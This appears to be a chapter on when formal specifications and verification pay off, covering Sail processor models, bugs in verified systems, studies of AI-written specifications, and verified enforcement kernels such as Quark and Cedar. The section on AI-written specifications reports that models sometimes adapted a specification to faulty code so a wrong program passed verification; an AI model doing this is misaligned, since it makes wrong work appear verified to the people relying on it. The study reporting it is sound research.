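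In *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (2019), Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues translated Arm's pseudocode into Sail, a language for describing processors. They wrote models by hand for other processor families, including RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use. Tools use a Sail model to generate an emulator and definitions for proof assistants.

| Sail model | Lines | Operating systems that start on it |
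|---|---|---|
| Arm v8.3-A, public version | 23,000 | none reported |
| Arm v8.3-A, internal version | 30,000 | Linux |
| RISC-V | 5,000 | Linux and seL4 |
| MIPS | 2,000 | FreeBSD |

The Arm models cover only part of the architecture. *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* (Sewell, 2019) reports that a model of the later Armv8.5-A had 125,000 lines. For processors, *n* is the number of designs rather than chips, but compilers, operating systems and proofs about machine code can use the same model. Research groups had previously written their own models of small parts of an instruction set, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that this made it hard to spread the work of validation.

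Public test suites are easier to share. The RISC-V model passed the 181 tests that applied to it, and Arm's internal suite for its 64-bit instructions has over 11,000 test programs. But test suites can contain errors too. Many of Arm's tests for small processors relied on behavior that the architecture does not specify. Nobody had noticed, because the processors happened to behave as the tests required.

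### How an error in a shared specification spreads

If ten teams misread a requirement in different ways, their programs fail in different situations, but ten programs verified against a shared specification with a wrong requirement all have the same fault. If a requirement is missing from the specification, any of the programs may have the resulting fault, and no proof will reveal it.

Arm's specification for small processors still contained errors after extensive testing. Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, found twelve more bugs in it, two of which affected security. A chip maker that followed the text exactly could have built the security flaws into its processors. But Arm could correct the text once for everyone, which is harder when each team has misread it differently. Because the harm from an error grows with the number of implementations and the work of looking for it does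 not, a more widely shared specification justifies more checking.

Some of the best evidence about where verified systems fail comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017). For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs:

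- Eleven were in the unverified code between the verified part and the operating system or network. One in Verdi allowed a client to inject commands.
- Three were in specifications. IronFleet's did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once.
- Two were in the verification tools. One could make an incorrect program pass as verified.

The study found sixteen bugs in three research systems, none of them in the verified protocol code. Most were in unverified connecting code, like Yxv6's bugs, and each new implementation may need its own version of that code. That additional work is *s* in the break-even formula. Only three of the bugs were in specifications, but such faults would do more damage in a widely shared specification. The sample is too small to predict the proportions in other systems.

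### Checking a long specification without reading all of it

The TCP and SibylFS teams ran their specifications against recorded behavior, which can also show which parts of a specification nobody has tested. When Armstrong and colleagues booted FreeBSD on their MIPS model, the run executed 84.8 percent of the lines in the generated emulator, and a test suite executed 97.8 percent. A reviewer with little time could start with the rules behind the lines that neither run executed. However, executing a rule does not show that it is correct. The Arm model booted a 2016 version of Linux, but newer versions had problems whose cause the team had not fully diagnosed.

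A reviewer can also have a machine check whether expected consequences follow from a specification, as with the statement about members' prices in the discount example. This is useful because specifications are bad at describing what must never happen, as Reid points out in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*. Reid found the twelve bugs by taking statements about what must never happen from the English text of Arm's manual and trying to prove them from the pseudocode.

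Armstrong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a simpler description of how Arm processors translate memory addresses matches the official one, whose main function alone has over 500 lines. The proof exposed a missing reversal of byte order and several places where the official pseudocode might use a variable before setting it. Arm confirmed these errors.

Proving consequences covers only the consequences somebody thought to state. *Mutation* helps find the gaps. A tool makes a small change to the specification, such as deleting a clause, and reruns the tests and proofs. If everything still passes, either the clause was redundant or nothing was checking it. A tool can also change a correct program and check whether the specification rejects the result.

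Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, use an example that works well here. A program must sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others in place. The specification has three clauses:

```
the output is a permutation of the input
elements at all other positions stay the same
elements at positions 0, 3, 6, ... are in order
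```

For the input 5, 1, 3, 2, the correct output is 2, 1, 3, 5. A changed program that sorts the whole list returns 1, 2, 3, 5. This output is a permutation of the input, and its elements at positions 0 and 3 are in order, so only the middle clause excludes it. Without that clause, the specification would accept the changed program, and the reviewer would know something was missing.

Finally, several parties can write down the same requirements independently and compare the results. At Arm, the English text and the pseudocode once disagreed. A test originally followed the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, so somebody changed the test to match the simulator. The test then failed on the executable specification, which exposed the disagreement. Only the architects could resolve it, and they said that the pseudocode was right, so Arm had to correct the English text, the test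 and the simulator.

People working independently may also make the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Specifications drafted by similar AI models could well share misreadings too, so agreement between two drafts from the same model is weak evidence that they are correct.

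### How faithful AI-written specifications are

If AI systems could write specifications that match what people asked for, *F* would fall sharply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether they can, using 500 programming contest problems. They gave three language models the problem text and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. 903 of the 1,403 programs were wrong. If a specification is faithful, verification should fail for a wrong program.

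For each model, the study could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong or too complex to classify. Between 4 and 9 percent of the wrong programs passed verification, depending on the model. In more than half of these cases, the model had adapted the specification to the faulty code, and in the rest, the specification was too weak to expose the fault. These are the worst outcomes for someone who relies on proofs, because the verifier accepts a wrong program.

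The models also wrote provable specifications more often when they worked without the requirement. For correct programs, verification succeeded in 23 percent of cases when the models saw only the code, but in 18 percent when they also saw the problem text. One program computes the number of cells in a diamond shape as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that repeated this formula. The proof succeeded, but it would also have succeeded if the same wrong formula had appeared in both places. Given the problem text as well, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that builds each diamond from the next smaller one. A proof of this specification would be better evidence of correctness, but the verifier could not complete it.

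Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically, using up to 40 test cases for each, and the resulting labels agreed only moderately with human judgments. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared, so current systems may do considerably better.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on 164 short programming tasks. A specification had to accept every correct example, 756 per task on average, and reject ten wrong ones produced by changed programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent of the tasks. But Gemini also had to prove that each specification accepted the correct examples, and it could do so for only 30 percent of the specifications written by human experts. The low score therefore mainly reflects how hard the proofs were for a model from late 2025, and is weak evidence about whether the specifications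 were faithful.

Models do better when people have already stated the intended behavior. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with descriptions of what each should do, and asked them to add whatever the verifier VeriFast needed for a proof. The models preserved the intended behavior in 92 percent of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31 percent of the functions passed verification.

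The finished programs in this study averaged 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification, but many of the 81 lines only guide the proof, so these figures are weaker evidence for a high minimum specification length than they appear. One function, which adds an element to the end of a list, has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of such guidance. Its conditions take two lines and depend on a short definition of a list. They require only that the function receive a well-formed list and return one, so a function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy them.

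These results support using AI to draft a shared specification, as long as people validate the draft. If 120 implementations will use it, a manufacturer can justify spending several weeks on tests, mutations and expert review.

### Applications with a single implementation

A company that needs one program to handle its own orders has *n* = 1. The specification is then worth writing only if writing and validating it takes less work than reviewing the code. This is unlikely for business rules like the discount calculation discussed earlier, because the specification and the code are about the same length.

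Changing requirements could help the specification or hurt it. Let *f* be the weekly cost of updating the specification and *c* the weekly cost of reviewing changes to the code. After *t* weeks, a single program's specification has paid for itself if

`F + f·t < r + c·t`

Suppose *F* is 100 hours, *r* is 20 hours and *c* is 2 hours a week. If *f*, the time spent updating the specification, is 1 hour a week, the specification breaks even after 80 weeks, provided the company still uses the program by then. If *f* is 2 hours or more, it never breaks even. When rules change every week, *f* is unlikely to be much smaller than *c*, because each new rule needs a new line in either text. Recorded behavior also becomes less useful for validation, because older orders were processed under rules that have since changed.

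Parts of such an application can still use shared specifications, because thousands of companies need the same database, payment protocol and currency arithmetic. But somebody still has to check each company's own rules in some form.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check generated code with less reading. The tool translates the code into structured English by mostly fixed rules, and a language model marks the lines that may not match the user's request. The user answers questions about those lines instead of reading the whole description. In a study of 394 bugs in code from two models, 82 to 83 percent were visible in the English version. To spot most of these, a reader needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it.

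On two sets of programming tasks, this process raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 29–73 percent to 65–94 percent, depending on the model and task. The largest group of visible bugs came from requests that did not specify something, such as whether to drop incomplete records or report an error. A user can answer such a question about a single program in a few seconds. But the user sees only the questions the model raises, so a mismatch the model overlooks can remain in the program.

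## Verifying a small enforcement kernel instead of the whole application

A company whose application has only one implementation will rarely recover the cost of specifying it in full. It can still guarantee that certain harmful actions never happen by building an *enforcement kernel*, a small verified component through which all consequential actions of a larger unverified program must pass. For example, if a billing program can record charges only through a verified ledger, the ledger's rules hold no matter how many mistakes the program contains.

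An adequate specification of the billing program would still have to contain every price and discount, so this design does not lower the specification's minimum length. The company does not write that specification, so its guarantee rules out only some unacceptable programs.

### How the design works

The company takes four steps:

1. It isolates the large program, so that the program cannot reach the network, the disk or the database directly.
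2. It gives the program a channel to the kernel, which carries out consequential actions on the program's behalf.
3. It specifies which requests the kernel permits, given what has happened so far.
4. It proves that the kernel carries out only those requests, and that the isolation works.

The program must not be able to bypass the kernel. Schneider gives the example, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), of a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the rule fails if the kernel's definition of "send" misses one. A reviewer therefore has to know the system as well as the rule. The program must also be unable to tamper with the kernel, for instance by overwriting the variable that records whether the program has read a file.

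The kernel also needs a correct view of the state it judges. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a library for *leases*, which are locks that expire after a set time. A program that checks its lease and then pauses may resume after the lease has expired and another program has taken over. The library therefore also offers a write that the database accepts only if the program still holds the lease. Because the check is part of the write, the result does not depend on anybody's clock. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, spent about three hours on the library and never read the implementation, which an AI agent produced in a day. Brooker would not hold most business logic to the same standard.

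### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. It can enforce a rule only if

```
whether a run is acceptable does not depend on the program's other runs
if a finite run is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it
if a run is unacceptable, so is some finite beginning of it
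```

The first condition is necessary because the monitor observes only the run in progress. The second is necessary because the monitor cannot wait for a later step to make up for a violation, since the program might end first. The third is necessary because the monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties, like the rules for QUIC packets.

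Confidentiality fails the first condition because checking it requires comparing runs of the program. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

In another of Schneider's examples, the policy forbids a seller who has received a payment from doing anything except providing the service. A monitor can enforce this, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. The rule that service must eventually follow payment is a liveness property, and no monitor of this kind can enforce it, because the seller might still deliver no matter how long the customer has waited.

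A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. "The seller delivers within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a violation is certain once 60 seconds pass without delivery. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time continues to pass.

If several monitors each enforce a rule of this kind on the same program, together they enforce all the rules, so a reviewer can read each rule separately.

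*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. These can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a shop's program must either charge a customer and send a download code, or do neither. A run with only the charge is unacceptable, but sending the code would make it acceptable, so this is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to forbid the charge. An edit automaton can hold the charge back until the program sends the code, and then carry out both. If the program never sends the code, the customer is never charged.

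### The Quark browser

Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (2012), built a web browser called Quark around a verified kernel. Each tab runs WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in its own process, and a *sandbox* keeps that process away from the network, the disk and the screen. When a tab requests a connection, the kernel compares the requested address with the tab's domain, which the user enters when opening the tab. A tab for google.com can connect to mail.google.com but not to amazon.com. The tab can still request a page from another site through the kernel, but the kernel fetches it without the user's *cookies*, the small records that sites use to recognize logged-in users.

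The proofs hold even if an attacker has taken complete control of a tab. They show that one tab cannot affect how the kernel responds to another, that a tab can reach only its own domain's cookies, and that the address bar always shows the selected tab's domain.

| Part of Quark | Lines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | 142 | People have to read them |
| Specification of basic operations, such as reading from a channel | 143 | People have to read it |
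| Code for these operations | 538 | Trusted without proof |
| Kernel | 859 | Proved |
| Proofs | 4,383 | Checked by machine |
| Processes for tabs, input, output and cookies | 841 | Unverified |
| WebKit | 969,109 | Unverified |

Someone who relies on the proofs can read the first two items, which total 285 lines, instead of the kernel's 859, although the properties also use definitions from elsewhere in the specification. Jang and colleagues first wrote an equivalent, unverified kernel in 305 lines of Python. The specification is therefore about as long as a clean implementation of the kernel, and the proof mainly adds certainty. Nearly all the reduction in reading comes from the sandbox, which removes the need to review almost a million lines of WebKit.

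But Jang and colleagues trusted the sandbox, the operating system and the compiler without verifying them. Verified isolation has become more practical since then. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon has proved the correctness of key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines from one another.

Building Quark took about six person-months. The ten most popular websites took an average of 24 percent longer to load in Quark than in an ordinary WebKit browser, with a range from 5 to 42 percent.

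Quark's kernel could not enforce every rule that browsers normally follow. For example, a page may display an image from another site, but its scripts may not read the image's data. The kernel can detect that a tab has received the image but not what the tab does with it, so the unverified WebKit code has to enforce this rule. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, this method requires a system that can be divided into parts and a policy about access to resources. The image rule does not meet the second condition because it restricts what a tab does with the image after receiving it.

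### Trusted controllers and checkable results

An aircraft's flight controller can't be safely stopped the way a browser tab can. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore switches to a simple trusted controller when the complex one is about to make the system unsafe. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup control laws came from the older 747.

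Suppose a complex program controls the flow of water into a 1,000-liter tank. At most 5 liters flow in per second, the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the inlet valve takes 4 seconds to close. The trusted controller does nothing except close the valve. At worst, water flows at the full rate until the next check and then while the valve closes, which adds 5 × 14 = 70 liters. The monitor therefore lets the complex program continue only if

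`level + 70 ≤ 1,000`

The complex program keeps control while the tank holds 930 liters or less, and above that the valve closes. As long as the level sensor is accurate, the tank never overflows, even if the program is a neural network nobody understands. But the rule allows the tank to stay empty. The method also needs a simple fallback controller that people can accept for a while. A payroll system has none, because a simple program that paid everyone the same amount would be wrong for nearly everybody.

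Another approach is to have the complex program produce a *certificate* along with its result, which a small checker uses to confirm that the result is correct. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds the numbers 4 and −5 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

`4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18`

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, and so divides 18, which means no common divisor is larger than 18. The checker needs a few lines of arithmetic, and the program that finds the numbers can use any method. But if the program fails to find a certificate, the user gets no answer.

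A machine-checked proof is also a certificate, and even a very long one can be quick to check. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several independent checkers that accept a 15.9-million-line export containing library material and all the proofs about Cedar, a language for access rules. The fastest checker takes about ten seconds. Schneider describes *proof-carrying code*, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a security policy. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't need a monitor while the program runs.

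Certificates help most when the specification is already short. For factoring, a checker multiplies the factors and confirms that each is prime. Certificates don't help with the discount calculation, because the simplest way to check a price is to calculate it again.

### Cedar

AWS developed Cedar so that applications could keep their access rules separate from the rest of their code. An application sends Cedar's *authorization engine* a request, such as "may this user delete this list?", and the engine allows or denies it. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, give an example from an application for to-do lists. In words, its policies are:

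```
permit  anyone to do anything with a list they own
permit  a list's readers and editors to read it
forbid  interns to create lists
```

Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. If evaluating a policy causes an error, the engine ignores that policy. A misspelled name in a "forbid" policy could therefore cancel the ban, so Cedar includes a validator that finds such mistakes in advance.

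Disselkoen and colleagues modeled Cedar in the language Lean and proved properties of the model. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |

Excluding the parser, the model is about one seventh as long as the Rust code. But the model is also a clean, working implementation, which took a median of 6 microseconds to reach a decision in tests, compared with 10 for the Rust version. As with Timsort, the difference in length therefore comes mainly from optimizations, error messages and unmodeled features in the production code. Some of the proved properties are much shorter than the model, such as "if any forbid policy applies, the request is denied".

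AWS tests the Rust engine against the model by running both on millions of random inputs every day and comparing the results, but it has not proved that the two match. Random testing had found 21 bugs by 2024, and work on the proofs had found four more in the validator. The tests missed other bugs, including an error in how the Rust evaluator decided whether one item belongs to another. Because only the model is verified, Cedar gives weaker assurance than Quark, whose proof covers the kernel itself.

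In June 2025 AWS released tools that answer questions about a set of policies, such as whether anyone except the owner could ever view a file. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a verified framework for such analyses, with 2,239 lines of model and 21,747 lines of proof. Building five analyses with it and proving them correct took one working day.

Cedar also moved to a neutral organization, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, as InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026) reported in January. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among its users. In November, Raman (2026) explained in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA's OpenShell was adopting Cedar for sandbox rules partly because a machine can always determine how two Cedar policies compare.

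Two flaws with 2026 identifiers were in the code that connects applications to the engine. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an adapter for web servers matched requests to Cedar actions by their full address, while the server used only part of the address to choose what to run. The engine could therefore correctly evaluate a different action from the one the server ran. NVD's *CVE-2026-55772* describes a flaw in Cedar's Java library that could make the engine treat one type of data as another. Later versions fix both. In each case the engine could receive input that misrepresented what it was evaluating, and no proof about the engine alone could have revealed that.

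### A billing ledger

Suppose a company's billing program can record charges only through a verified ledger. Each posting is a list of amounts for different accounts. A sale adds the price to the customer's account and subtracts it from the sales account, so the amounts add up to zero. Each customer also has a monthly cap, which stays fixed during the month. The specification is short:

```
post(entries):
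  require the amounts in entries add up to 0
  for each customer c in entries:
    require total(c) + amount(c) <= cap(c)
  record the entries and update the totals
```

Here `amount(c)` is the sum of the posting's entries for customer *c*, and `total(c)` is what the ledger has charged *c* so far this month, less refunds. The proof is by induction. Every total starts the month at zero, below its cap. An accepted posting leaves the books balanced and every total within its cap, and a rejected posting changes nothing.

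The ledger has to check and record each posting in a single step. Suppose a customer with a cap of $500 has a total of $448, and two charges of $40 arrive at once. Either charge alone would bring the total to $488, but if the ledger checked both before recording either, the total would reach $528.

In the discount example, the shop member's $240 purchase should cost $196, but it comes to $198 if the billing program applies the voucher first. If the member's total was $250, the new total is $448 and the entries balance, so the ledger accepts the posting. The same mistake for 100,000 customers would overcharge them by $200,000 in total without breaking a ledger rule.

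A further rule could require that no charge exceed the list price of the goods. This rule needs a price list but no discount rules, and would stop a charge of $2,400 for these goods but not the charge of $198. To guarantee the right price, the ledger would have to calculate the discount itself, so its specification would contain the discount rules. For tax rules, nearly the whole calculation would have to move into the kernel.

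The short specification also does not limit refunds. A faulty program could credit a customer with a million dollars, as long as it took the same amount from the sales account. Requiring every total to stay at zero or above would prevent this, but it would also block a refund this month for something the customer bought last month. A rule that handles such refunds correctly has to refer to earlier purchases, so it is longer.

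### Where the length problem returns

Quark's policy grew in the same way. Facebook loads much of its data from a different domain, fbcdn.net, which a Facebook tab may not connect to directly. Fetching that data through the kernel was slow, so Jang and colleagues hand-wrote lists of extra permitted domains for popular sites. Other features stopped working, such as combining logged-in content from several sites on one page. Supporting them would require more detailed rules about which parts of a page may communicate.

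A company with 50 job roles and 200 kinds of action has to make 10,000 yes/no decisions about who may do what. If these decisions followed no pattern, the policy would be about as long as a table of all of them, by the same counting argument as for the insurer. Actual policies are usually more regular, and naming groups such as "editors" makes them shorter. AWS, discussing a gateway that uses Cedar to control AI agents' access to tools, says the policies have to be easier to reason about than the behavior they govern.

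A richer policy language can also shorten policies, but it lengthens the engine. When Cedar added dates and durations, its formal model and proofs grew by 950 lines, and Torlak's framework grew by 2,537. But all users share the longer engine, while each company has to review its own policies.

Analysis tools reduce how much a reviewer has to read. After a policy changes, a tool can look for a request that the new version allows and the old one denied, and the reviewer can start with that example. Torlak's tool found possible mistakes in three of eight published example applications, although none of the three had more than 15 policies. The mistakes were redundant policies and policies that others made ineffective. But only someone who knows the company can decide what the policies should allow, such as whether interns should be able to create lists.

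A program can also cause harm using only permitted actions. A compromised Quark tab can misuse its own site's data, and a bank's tab could show a false balance beneath the correct domain name. To prevent this, the kernel would need rules about the meaning of the page, which would require a specification of the bank's website.

The kernel also does not ensure that the program is useful. A browser that displays nothing and a billing program that never sends an invoice both satisfy their kernels' rules. These failures are easy to notice because the user sees a blank page or the company receives no money. An overcharge of $2 is much harder to notice, so a company that relies on a ledger still needs to test its prices.
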